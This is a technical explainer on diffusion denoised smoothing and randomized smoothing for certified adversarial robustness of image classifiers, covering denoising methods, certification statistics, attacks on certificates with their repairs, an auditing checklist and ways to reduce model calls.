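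The reason is that the two procedures return different kinds of image. Many different clean images could have produced a given noisy one. The single-step estimate approximates their average, so it preserves what they share and blurs the rest. The full process instead produces one of these images in full detail. The result looks more like a photograph, but the details may belong to a different animal. Carlini and colleagues describe this as handing part of the classification to the denoiser, since it determines what the picture shows before the classifier receives it. Each step of the full process also adds noise that hides a little more of the original.

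The added randomness spreads the votes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests multi-step denoising with the same diffusion model and classifier, and also attributes extra variance to the additional steps. Denoising each noisy copy five times and taking a vote among the results raised certified accuracy because it concentrated the predictions on the top class. DensePure, an earlier method, works the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that it performed much better than single-step denoising but required much more computation, because it repeats the slowest part of the pipeline many times for every copy.

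A deterministic sampler avoids the problem at its source. It also refines the image over many steps but adds no fresh noise along the way. Carlini and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10 that takes 18 steps and runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. They measured how often a classifier recognised the denoised images:

| Classifier and denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
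| Wide-ResNet, one step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet, deterministic sampler | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer, one step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| Vision transformer, deterministic sampler | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The Wide-ResNet was trained only on CIFAR-10, while the transformer was also trained on a much larger set of images. The sampler helps the Wide-ResNet far more, probably because its sharper output is closer to the clean images that network was trained on. These are accuracies for single denoised images, not certified accuracies. Certifying an image this way would take 35 runs of the diffusion model for each of many thousands of noisy copies, which is a lot of computation.

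A diffusion model used for a single step is just a denoiser. To find out why it might beat a denoiser trained for exactly the noise level in use, Carlini and colleagues trained seven models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. With a model trained only at σ = 0.5, the classifier recognised 60.1% of the images at that level. Training at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 together raised this to 68.1%, and the standard diffusion training, which covers a much wider range, raised it to 72.3%. At σ = 0.25, the same comparison gave 79.0%, 81.6% and 85.5%. The widest range did slightly worse only at σ = 1.0, where it reached 44.8%, compared with 46.0% for a range that stopped at 1.0.

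They do not explain the effect. A plausible reason is that the model learns fine texture from light noise and overall shape from heavy noise, and both help at the levels in between. A denoiser trained at one noise level fails at others. With the one trained at σ = 0.25, the classifier's accuracy was only 16.2% at σ = 0.5. A diffusion model works at every noise level, so its user can change σ without training another denoiser.

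### Unfamiliar images and invented content

Denoised images still differ from clean ones, and the difference grows with σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* derives this from the single-step formula. If ε is the true noise and ε̂ the model's estimate of it, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

so any error in the estimate reaches the classifier multiplied by the noise level. Measurements on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images agree. The distance between clean and denoised images rises steadily with σ, both in ℓ₂ size and on a scale designed to match human judgements of similarity.

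This difference causes errors in two ways. The first is covariate shift, in which the classifier receives inputs unlike those it trained on, although the right answer is still visible in them. A classifier can learn to recognise a blurred dog, for example. The second occurs at high noise levels, where the diffusion model may produce a clear picture of something else. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, call such images hallucinated, and no classifier can be expected to recover the original class from them. Carlini and colleagues attribute their weak results at large radii to invented content.

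Classifiers also vary widely in how well they cope with denoised images, and their accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to which will perform well when smoothed. Jeong and Shin took the diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues had used and paired it with a smaller vision transformer, which scores 85.2% on clean ImageNet images compared with BEiT-large's 88.6%. At σ = 1.0, their smoothed classifier was 30.6% accurate, about half of BEiT-large's 60.0%.

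### Training on denoised images

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images with their correct labels. When Carlini and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.8% for the Wide-ResNet and from 63.0% to 65.5% for the transformer. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet slightly outperformed the untuned transformer, so fine-tuning made up for the smaller network's lack of extra training data.

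But some of these training images are hallucinated, and fine-tuning on them teaches the classifier to give images the wrong labels. To filter them out, Jang and colleagues generate several denoised copies of each clean image and keep those that the classifier already assigns to the right class. If there are none, they keep the copy that comes closest to being classified correctly. They repeat the selection throughout training, because the classifier gradually learns to recognise copies that it missed at first. They also train on adversarially altered versions of the denoised images, but only where the classifier recognised every denoised copy of the clean image.

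Both filters matter. Jang and colleagues compared average certified radii on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, counting wrong predictions as zero. Ordinary fine-tuning on all denoised images gave an average of 0.633, and the full method gave 0.784. Without the filter on the adversarial part, training collapsed and accuracy fell to 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

On ImageNet they fine-tuned the classifier with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. These matrices had 0.9 million parameters, compared with 87 million in the classifier. Certified accuracy was 71.9% at radius 0.5 and 39.4% at radius 2.0. Carlini and colleagues got 71.1% and 29.5% with a classifier more than three times as large. The benefit is therefore concentrated at large radii, where the denoised images are worst.

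*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* does nearly the opposite and seeks out difficult images. It starts with random noise for each training image, as usual, then computes how the classifier's error depends on that noise and changes the noise in the direction that increases the error. The classifier trains on the denoised image. One such change per image was enough for the main results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

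Its ImageNet experiment compares three versions of an 87-million-parameter BEiT classifier. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 62% without fine-tuning, 68% with ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images and 74% with the new method. At radius 3.0, the figures were 13%, 22% and 29%. The experiment used only σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. The version without fine-tuning would probably have done better at radius 0.5 with less noise, because Carlini and colleagues got their best result at that radius with σ = 0.25.

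### Adding a little noise back

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve a classifier already trained on noisy images by using a diffusion model to denoise its inputs. Simply combining the two lowered the certified accuracy of BEiT-large at radius 0.5 from 70.2% to 60.2%. The classifier had learned to classify noisy images and was now receiving smooth ones.

DiffSmooth adds noise again after denoising. For every denoised image, it creates several copies with a smaller amount of noise, runs the classifier on each and averages the confidence scores. The class with the highest average gets one vote. The certificate depends only on the original noise because all later steps count as part of the base classifier, which is allowed to be random. The extra classifier runs add relatively little computing time because the diffusion model takes up most of the total.

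With BEiT-large, DiffSmooth raised certified accuracy to 77.2% at radius 0.5 and from 38.4% to 53.0% at radius 1.5. Both parts of the method are necessary. On a noise-trained ResNet-50, adding the second noise without the diffusion step cut certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45% to 24% or less. However, DiffSmooth loses the main advantage of denoised smoothing because it requires training the classifier on noisy images first. For BEiT-large, that training took 30 passes through the ImageNet training set.

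### Combining several noise levels

Jeong and Shin studied how smoothed classifiers fail. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier failed on about half of the images. Most of these failures were close votes, in which no class won more than half of the vote. Close votes made up 43.8% of all images, while confident mistakes made up only 7.6%. A close vote suggests that the noise has hidden too much of the image, and less noise might give the right answer.

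Because of that warning, their cascade starts at the highest noise level and accepts the winning class if it gets more than half of the vote. Otherwise it tries the next lower level, and abstains if the lowest also fails. The certificate must also rule out an attacker turning an inconclusive vote at a higher level into a majority for the wrong class. Suppose the cascade stops at σ = 0.5 with a top-class probability of 0.9, which alone certifies a radius of 0.64. If some other class had 30% of the vote at σ = 1.0, a perturbation of size 0.52 might be enough to lift it to 50%, so the certified radius is only 0.52.

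On ImageNet, the cascade raised accuracy on unattacked images from 30.6% for σ = 1.0 alone to 69.0%, and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.6%. But at small radii it did worse than low noise alone. At radius 0.5 its certified accuracy was 42.4%, compared with 61.4% for σ = 0.25, which cannot certify a radius of 1.0.

A cascade doesn't catch confident mistakes, so Jeong and Shin also fine-tuned the diffusion model to make fewer of them. One part of their training objective favors denoised images that the classifier labels correctly. When two noisy copies of an image receive the same wrong label, another part pushes the two predictions apart so that the vote becomes close. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 44.0%, but certified accuracy at radius 2.0 fell to 14.1%.

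Fine-tuning the denoiser has the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged, and it seems to work about as well as fine-tuning the classifier. In a CIFAR-10 comparison at σ = 0.5, fine-tuning either one raised the average certified radius from 0.639 to 0.664, and fine-tuning both raised it to 0.673.

### How the results compare

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for the main methods. Each entry uses whichever noise level worked best at that radius, so the figures in a row come from several smoothed classifiers. Jeong and Shin object to this convention because no single classifier achieves them all. The table omits their cascade because it is one classifier for all radii.

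| Method | What it trains | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | a denoiser | 33% | 14% | 6% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | nothing | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | the classifier, on noisy images | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% |
| Jang and colleagues | 1% of the classifier | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | the classifier, on denoised images | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

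The 2025 results in the last row come from 100 test images. The 74% therefore has a margin of about nine points either way from sampling error alone, and can't be distinguished from the 71.9% above it or from the 77.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured on 500 images in 2023. The 2025 work presents its results as the state of the art, but its comparisons leave out DiffSmooth.

On CIFAR-10, the same work reached 46.6% at radius 1.0, about four points above the next best of these methods. Others did better at smaller radii. Jang and colleagues certified 80.3% at radius 0.25, compared with 69.6% for the 2025 method, and Zhang and colleagues certified 57.0% at radius 0.75, compared with 54.6% for the 2025 method. Jang and colleagues used a large vision transformer pretrained on extra data, while the other two used a much smaller ResNet-110.

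### Tasks other than classification

An image can lose a lot of detail and still belong to the same class. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) measured how denoising affects tasks that depend more on detail than classification does. It tested DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, on classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel), depth estimation and image retrieval.

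Adding heavy noise and then removing it in a single denoising step substantially reduced performance on clean images. For the smallest version of DINOv2, classification accuracy fell from 94.9% to 80.6%, the segmentation score from 79.3 to 61.3 and the retrieval score from 84.5 to 62.0. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from the picture and left the segmentation map empty. Depth estimation worsened most, with error increasing by up to 57% in the largest version. Larger models started with better scores but lost about the same proportion of their performance.

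With light noise, the same procedure left performance almost unchanged but gave little protection. Classification accuracy fell to 46.3% under one attack and to 2.2% under a stronger one. Belousov and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and performance remains unsolved. However, their two settings correspond to roughly σ = 0.02 and σ = 1.0 on the diffusion model's standard noise schedule, which leaves out the range between 0.25 and 0.5 where denoised smoothing works best on ImageNet.

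The experiments also provide little evidence about certificates, because Belousov and colleagues denoised each image and ran specific attacks on the result but did not compute certified radii. With heavy noise, all their attacks failed, including ones that took the denoiser into account.

### What "off-the-shelf" still means

Carlini and colleagues used both networks as downloaded, and their result at radius 0.5 on ImageNet is still close to the best. At radius 2.0, the methods that train the classifier are 8 to 10 points ahead. The claim that smoothing works with off-the-shelf models is therefore fair for small radii and a strong classifier, but much less so for large radii.

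Fine-tuning requires access to the weights and a set of labelled images, and the researchers tuned a separate classifier for each noise level. The owner then has several models to validate, a burden Salman and colleagues wanted to spare providers of image-recognition services. LoRA makes this more manageable because it leaves the original weights unchanged. The owner can store one small set of additional weights per noise level and switch them off for ordinary use.

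Off-the-shelf denoisers are available only for some kinds of image. Carlini and colleagues tested on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, each with a diffusion model trained on that dataset. A hospital with a good X-ray classifier would first have to find or train a diffusion model for X-rays.

A customer with only API access cannot tune the classifier but can still use the untuned pipeline. How well it works depends on how the classifier handles denoised images. This can vary widely, as it did for the two ImageNet classifiers that scored 30.6% and 60.0% at the same noise level. The customer can check by sending a few hundred denoised test images to the service before paying for the many thousands of calls that certification needs.

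## Running the sampling and stating what is guaranteed

A program certifies an input by estimating the top-class probability from a sample of noisy copies and allowing for sampling error. Later work has largely kept the two procedures that Cohen and colleagues gave for this: CERTIFY, which returns a class and a radius, and PREDICT, which returns only a class. Both abstain when the vote is too close.

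### Certifying one input

The user chooses a noise level σ, a failure probability α and two sample sizes, n₀ and n. Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.001, n₀ = 100 and n = 100,000. CERTIFY then takes four steps:

1. Make n₀ noisy copies of the input and run the base classifier on each. The class with the most votes becomes the candidate.
2. Discard those votes, make n new noisy copies, and count the number k that the base classifier assigns to the candidate.
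3. From k and n, calculate a lower bound on the candidate's true probability that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 3 normally uses the 1934 Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the value of p for which a class with true probability p would get at least k of n votes with probability exactly α. A lower true probability would make a count this high even less likely. Statistical libraries usually return a two-sided interval that splits the error between its ends, so the code of Cohen and colleagues computes an interval with error 2α and uses only its lower end.

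A looser confidence bound gives a smaller certified radius. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the Hoeffding bound, which is simpler than Clopper-Pearson, in one demonstration with σ = 0.5. From a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies, the Hoeffding bound certifies a radius of 1.26, while Clopper-Pearson certifies 1.9.

The candidate class has to come from a separate sample because the bound is valid only if the class was fixed before the count. Suppose A and B each have a true probability of exactly one half, so the correct radius is zero. With 100 samples and α = 0.001, a class needs 66 votes for its bound to exceed ½. A class chosen in advance gets that many with probability 0.0009, which is within α. But if the procedure picks the winner after counting, either class can reach 66, so the probability doubles to 0.0018, which exceeds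 α.

A wrong candidate wastes computing time but doesn't make the certificate less reliable, because its true probability is normally below ½ and CERTIFY will almost always abstain. The first sample can therefore be small.

For the same reason, the user must not keep rerunning the procedure after an abstention until it returns a certificate, or stop sampling as soon as the count looks good. Some sample-saving methods allow early stopping, but they use bounds designed for it.

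### The same vote with 100 and with 10,000 samples

Suppose σ is 0.5, α is 0.001 and 99% of the votes go to the candidate. With 100 samples, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the solution of

100 p⁹⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰⁰ = 0.001

The first term is the chance of exactly 99 votes and the second is the chance of all 100. The solution is p = 0.911. Φ⁻¹(0.911) is 1.35, so the certified radius is 0.67.

With 10,000 samples, of which 9,900 agree, the bound rises to 0.9865 and the radius to 1.11. If the true probability is 0.99, the theorem would allow a radius of 1.16. Increasing the samples from 100 to 10,000 adds 0.43 to the radius, and increasing them to 100,000 would add only about 0.04 more.

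### The ceiling when every vote agrees

If all n votes go to the candidate, the equation for the bound reduces to pⁿ = α. The bound is then α^(1/n), and the largest radius that n samples can certify is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001, this gives the following limits:

| Noisy copies | Ceiling | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
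| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

The ceiling applies even to a classifier that returns the same class for every input, whose true radius is infinite. It also rises very slowly with the number of samples. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000 for 4σ and 24 million for 5σ.

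This ceiling explains the sudden drops to zero in published tables. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues for σ = 0.5, certified accuracy is 29% at radius 1.5 and 0% at radius 2.0, because the ceiling for their 100,000 samples is 1.91. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12, certified accuracy falls from 60% at radius 0.25 to 0% at 0.5, because the ceiling is 0.46. The zeros mean that the sample was too small to certify those radii, not that an attacker could fool the classifier on every image.

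### Predicting without a radius

A classifier in daily use often needs only to return a class, which takes far fewer samples. PREDICT draws one set of samples and compares the two classes with the most votes. It computes the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each of those votes, would give a split at least as uneven. If that probability is α or less, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. With 100 votes shared between two classes and α = 0.001, the leader needs at least 67 votes. PREDICT doesn't need a separate set of samples to choose the candidate because the underlying theorem already accounts for picking the leader after the count.

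PREDICT can return the top class without a majority of the votes. If that class has 40 of 100 votes and the runner-up has 12, PREDICT returns it, while CERTIFY would abstain.

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Going from 100 to 10,000 samples cut abstentions by 11 percentage points, but 7 of those points became wrong answers and only 4 became correct ones, so stopping at 100 samples loses little accuracy. Predicting with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds per image, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate from 100,000 samples.

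With probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either abstains or returns the class that the smoothed classifier would return. Suppose a team certifies a clean image and later runs PREDICT on a version that an attacker has altered by less than the certified radius. PREDICT can return a class other than the certified one only if the certificate or the prediction is wrong, which happens with probability at most 2α.

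### What the failure probability covers

The failure probability α applies to a single run of CERTIFY on one input, with the base classifier and noise level fixed and only the random noise varying. With α = 0.001, the probability that a run returns a certificate the theorem doesn't support is at most 0.001. This doesn't mean that attackers can fool the classifier on 0.1% of inputs. The guarantee is pointwise, which means it holds for every input separately, including very unusual ones. Some methods that need less computation offer only a marginal guarantee, which is an average over future inputs.

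Issuing 10,000 certificates at α = 0.001 produces at most ten errors on average. In each error, the lower bound is above the true probability, usually by a small amount, so the stated radius is slightly too large. Attackers could probably break fewer than ten of these certificates, because real networks are rarely as bad as the worst case in the proof, and the prediction may still be constant within the stated radius.

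A user who wants all 10,000 certificates to be correct at once with 99.9% probability can divide α by 10,000. For the example with 9,900 of 10,000 votes, this reduces the radius from 1.11 to 1.07.

Certified accuracy is also slightly uncertain, because some of the certificates it counts may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for this. They reported a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 ImageNet images, and the corrected figure for those images is at least 48.2%, with 99% confidence. The choice of images adds more uncertainty, about 4.4 points either way when estimating accuracy on ImageNet as a whole.

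The correction assumes independent noise for each image. Some implementations save time by using the same noise for the whole test set. As Voráček and Hein note, each certificate remains valid, but the errors are no longer independent. The expected number of errors among 10,000 certificates is still at most ten, but many could occur together.

### Whether a small chance of error matters

α can arguably be ignored because other errors are much more common. In the ImageNet experiment above, the smoothed classifier was wrong about 30% of the time. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million also requires no additional samples and reduces the radius in the same example only from 1.11 to 1.08. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet hardly depended on α.

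The opposing view is that a certificate should be a proof. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, contrast probabilistic certificates with formal verification, where a certified compiler translates every legal program correctly or reports an error. A probabilistic certificate doesn't give that assurance at any value of α. A developer can also cheat on a probabilistic certificate by trying many random seeds and publishing the most favourable result, whereas repeated attempts cannot make a false statement provable.

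However, deterministic verifiers also make mistakes when they run on real computers. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples of handwritten digits, then tested whether two verifiers would certify the digits at the exact distances where those examples were found. A correct verifier would certify none of them. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 cases (2.6%) on a very small network, and a mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 15.8% on an ordinarily trained network. The errors in distance may have been tiny, but a sound proof allows none, and these tools have no stated failure rate.

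The size of α is therefore a weak objection to smoothing, because the user can make it almost as small as they like. A stronger objection is that smoothing cannot satisfy a regulation or contract that requires a proof for each input, however small α is. If the regulation or contract allows a stated failure rate instead, a certificate with α at one in a million should be acceptable, provided that the auditor draws the noise.

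### Attacks that the failure probability leaves out

The parameter α covers only bad luck in the sampling. An attacker can cause trouble in other ways, even when every certificate is correct.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can look for a perturbation within the certified radius that makes PREDICT abstain at a high rate. The correct class keeps more than half of the vote within that radius, but near the edge it may keep only slightly more. In the example with a radius of 1.11, the theorem guarantees a vote share of at least 67% only up to a distance of 0.89. Beyond that, PREDICT with 100 samples may abstain about half of the time or more. With 10,000 samples, a share of about 52% is enough, and the width of this vulnerable outer strip shrinks from 0.22 to 0.02. A service that must always answer should subtract that width from its radius.

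An attacker may also have altered the input before anyone certifies it. The usual rule, which Zargarbashi and colleagues describe, is to fix a radius r in advance, certify the input as received, and reject it if its certified radius is below r. This rule is safe against changes smaller than r. But an attacker who can move the input further may push it deep into the region of another class, where CERTIFY will return the wrong class with a large radius. That certificate is correct for the altered input, so a large radius is not evidence against tampering.

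This rule also makes the published figures less reassuring. Moving an input by a distance d can reduce its certified radius by d. An image with a clean radius of 0.8 may have only 0.3 left after an attack of size 0.5, and a system that requires 0.5 will reject it. If the system requires a radius of r, a clean image needs about 2r to be sure of passing after an attack of size r. At σ = 0.5, the diffusion denoised classifier of Carlini and colleagues certified 67.8% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 but 54.3% at radius 1.0. Under attacks of size 0.5, a system that requires a radius of 0.5 is therefore guaranteed to accept and correctly classify 54.3% of the images.

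The guarantee also depends on the attacker not knowing the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and the clean input, but that the system draws fresh noise for every query. If a live service instead starts from the same random seed every time, the vote becomes a deterministic function of the input. The attacker can then search for an input that makes the vote wrong under that particular noise, and α no longer limits the chance of success. Reusing noise is harmless, however, for a test set chosen beforehand.

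An attacker who controls the random number generator can do more damage. Dahiya and colleagues altered one bit in every 64 inside a widely used generator, so the noise was no longer properly Gaussian. The resulting robustness certificates were off by a factor of up to 81. The standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect the change at their default settings. The attack requires access to the victim's software, but a normal audit would not detect it.

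### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. When a program adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum, and the rounded result can reveal the original value. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that exploits this. It takes one input, x, subtracts a stored constant, a = 210/255, adds the constant back, and returns class 1 if the result equals x and class 0 otherwise.

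In exact arithmetic, the answer would always be 1. In floating-point arithmetic, it is 1 for essentially all noisy copies of a but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 therefore certifies class 1 within a radius of at least 1.26 around a. This certificate is wrong, because the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the point 0, which is 0.82 from a.

The proof fails because it relies on the two clouds of noisy copies overlapping. After rounding, each cloud consists of separate points, and the clouds around two images may have almost no points in common. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein found a neighbour that differs by at most two brightness steps per value. The chance that a noisy copy of one image could also be a noisy copy of the other is about 2 in 10 million. A base classifier that can distinguish the two clouds can vote one way on the first and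 the opposite way on the second.

Voráček and Hein extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two classes. Standard smoothing certified all 1,000 at radius 3, although each had an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could hide such a component inside a normal network so that it acted only near a known test set. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the laboratory test and reduced their emissions.

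Their repair rounds every noisy image to whole brightness steps before the base classifier sees it. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. The program also draws the rounded noise directly, using random integers and a high-precision table of probabilities. The noise and the image are then both whole numbers, so adding them causes no rounding error. The only remaining assumption is a supply of fair random bits. On the one-input example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which is correct.

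For ordinary networks, the repair barely changes certified accuracy, which differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius in the main CIFAR-10 comparison. With the repair, certifying an ImageNet image with 10,000 samples took 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65 when all images shared the same noise, but 129 seconds with new noise for each image. The small differences in accuracy suggest that honestly trained networks do not gain certified accuracy from rounding, so the repair matters mainly when the model's supplier has a reason to cheat.

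Jin and colleagues reported a more worrying result for ordinary networks. They looked for perturbations just inside the certified radius, tried 1,000 slightly different versions of each, and counted the attack as successful if any version changed the smoothed prediction. On a small network for handwritten digits, the attack succeeded on up to 21% of the certified images.

That figure probably reflects sampling noise more than rounding, because it comes from votes of only 100 copies at σ = 7. Rounding errors do not depend on the number of copies, yet the success rate fell to 4.8% with 10,000 copies. At σ = 1 and 10,000 copies, the attack succeeded on one image out of 2,115. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result and point out that the attack accepted a bare majority as proof of a changed prediction. Near the edge of the radius, where the true vote may be almost even, some of 1,000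 attempts will succeed by chance. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to α.

They recommend interval arithmetic, which carries an upper and lower limit through every calculation. On linear classifiers, this reduced their attack's success to zero. Applying it only to the final radius formula would not fix smoothing, because the problem in Voráček and Hein's example occurs earlier, when the program adds the noise.

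### Votes from an approximation

A Clopper-Pearson bound applies only to the distribution its votes were sampled from. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network once, approximates how its output would vary under noise, and applies the bound to 100,000 samples from that approximation. The resulting α covers sampling error in those draws but not the difference between the approximation and the network. The paper proves that one step of the approximation is accurate when the output varies little, but the certified radius does not account for the remaining error.

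Their comparison suggests that this error is large. For ImageNet networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, they report 0.4% accuracy for standard smoothing and 67.0% for their method. If both figures are for the same network, as the comparison implies, the true smoothed classifier is right on about 0.4% of the images, so no valid certificate for it can give a certified accuracy of 67%.

### A checklist for a published certificate

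- Identify the certified system, including any denoiser and the noise level, and check that the deployed system takes the same vote.
- Check that the votes came from running the base classifier on noisy inputs.
- Divide the largest reported radius by σ. At α = 0.001, it cannot exceed 3.2 with 10,000 samples or 3.8 with 100,000.
- Look in the code for a separate sample to choose the candidate, a valid one-sided bound, and a sample size fixed in advance.
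- Multiply α by the number of certificates to get the largest expected number of errors. A claim about the whole batch needs a smaller α for each certificate.
- Ask who chose the random seed and whether anyone repeated the runs. If much depends on the result, certify some of the inputs again with new noise.
- Make sure that the model's answers do not depend on earlier calls. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that changes its answer after a million calls, and an API that updates its model halfway through a run could have a similar effect.
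- Require the rounded-noise procedure if the supplier of the model benefits from a good score.
- Count abstentions and wrong predictions as failures in certified accuracy, and check how many test images the figure is based on.
- For a live service, ask how many samples each prediction uses, what happens after an abstention, and whether the noise is new for every query.

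## Cutting the number of model calls

Every noisy copy in the vote requires one call to the base classifier. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, using 100,000 copies of each. Certifying their 500 ImageNet test images therefore took about 15 hours per noise level.

Faster hardware has not shortened certification, because the models have grown too. The diffusion pipeline of Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images a second on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, certifying one image from 100,000 noisy copies takes two minutes, eight times as long as in 2019, and certifying the full test set of 10,000 images takes 14 days on one GPU.

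The reported ImageNet latency is 1.5 seconds "per image" at a batch size of 32. A certificate from 10,000 noisy copies would take about four hours if that is the time for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a batch of 32. The second reading is more plausible, because at four hours each, the 1,000 test images would have taken 174 GPU-days per noise level.

Certification is even slower on small devices. Lin and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 images on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, using 100,000 copies of each image. One certificate took more than 11 minutes, even with a network designed to be small.

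Prediction takes far fewer model calls than certification. A developer can certify a test set once, and everyday predictions then need only about 100 calls each. But a system that rejects any input with too small a certified radius has to run the full certification on every query, so it has the most to gain from the methods below.

### What extra samples buy

The simplest way to save calls is to use fewer samples and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, estimate how much radius this costs on average. With n samples, the average certified radius is about

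1 − 1.64 z/√n

times what unlimited samples would give. Here z is Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), which is 3.29 for a failure probability of 0.001.

The formula follows from two approximations. The confidence bound lies below the true top-class probability p_A by about z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), the usual margin of error for a proportion. Multiplying that margin by the slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_A converts it into a loss of radius. The loss, as a fraction of the full radius, is z/√n times a factor that depends only on p_A. This factor is about 1.7 at p_A = 0.8, 1.3 at 0.9 and 1.6 at 0.99, and Seferis and colleagues get 1.64 for a whole dataset.

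They also estimate the loss in certified accuracy, averaged over a range of radii, at no more than about z/√n. For α = 0.001, the two formulas give:

| Noisy copies | Average radius, share of the limit | Largest average loss of certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 33 points |
| 1,000 | 83% | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 95% | 3 points |
| 100,000 | 98% | 1 point |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 samples therefore takes ten times as much computation and adds about 4% to the average radius. Seferis and colleagues conclude that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples are enough, with minimal loss. Their formula only partly supports this. Cutting 100,000 samples to 1,000 reduces the radius by 16%, which many users could accept, but cutting them to 100 reduces it by more than half.

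The law assumes that nearly all inputs have a p_A of at least 0.7 and that none is extremely close to 1. Inputs with close votes lose more of their radius than average. At p_A = 0.6, the same approximation leaves only about half of the radius with 1,000 samples. Very easy inputs also lose more, because the number of samples limits the radius that even a unanimous vote can certify. If p_A is one minus a billionth, the true radius is 6σ, but 10,000 samples can certify only 3.2σ.

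The law somewhat underestimates the certified radius at small sample sizes. When 99 of 100 votes agree, the exact bound certifies 58% of the radius that a true probability of 0.99 would allow, while the law predicts 46%. Seferis and colleagues tested the law on a vision-language model, where 100 samples gave about half the radius that 10,000 samples did, close to the predicted 49%.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

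A system with a fixed radius requirement only has to check whether each input can be certified at that radius, not find the largest radius it could certify. For most inputs, a few dozen or a few hundred votes can be enough for this check.

If the required radius and σ are both 0.5, the prediction qualifies when p_A is above Φ(1), or about 0.841. The Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't allow early stopping, so the program needs a confidence sequence, a bound that remains valid however often the program checks it.

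One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each vote, at odds that would be fair if p_A were exactly 0.841. For example, a vote for the candidate class multiplies the money by 0.95/0.841, or 1.13, and a vote against it multiplies the money by 0.05/0.159, or 0.32. If p_A is 0.841 or less, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. The program can therefore stop and certify the radius with α = 0.001 once the gambler reaches $1,000. This takes 57 votes if they are unanimous, and each dissenting vote adds about ten more calls. A second gambler who bets the other way allows the program to stop early without certifying the radius.

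When p_A is very close to 0.841, neither gambler wins quickly. The program then uses up its budget and abstains, so the hardest inputs still take as many model calls as before.

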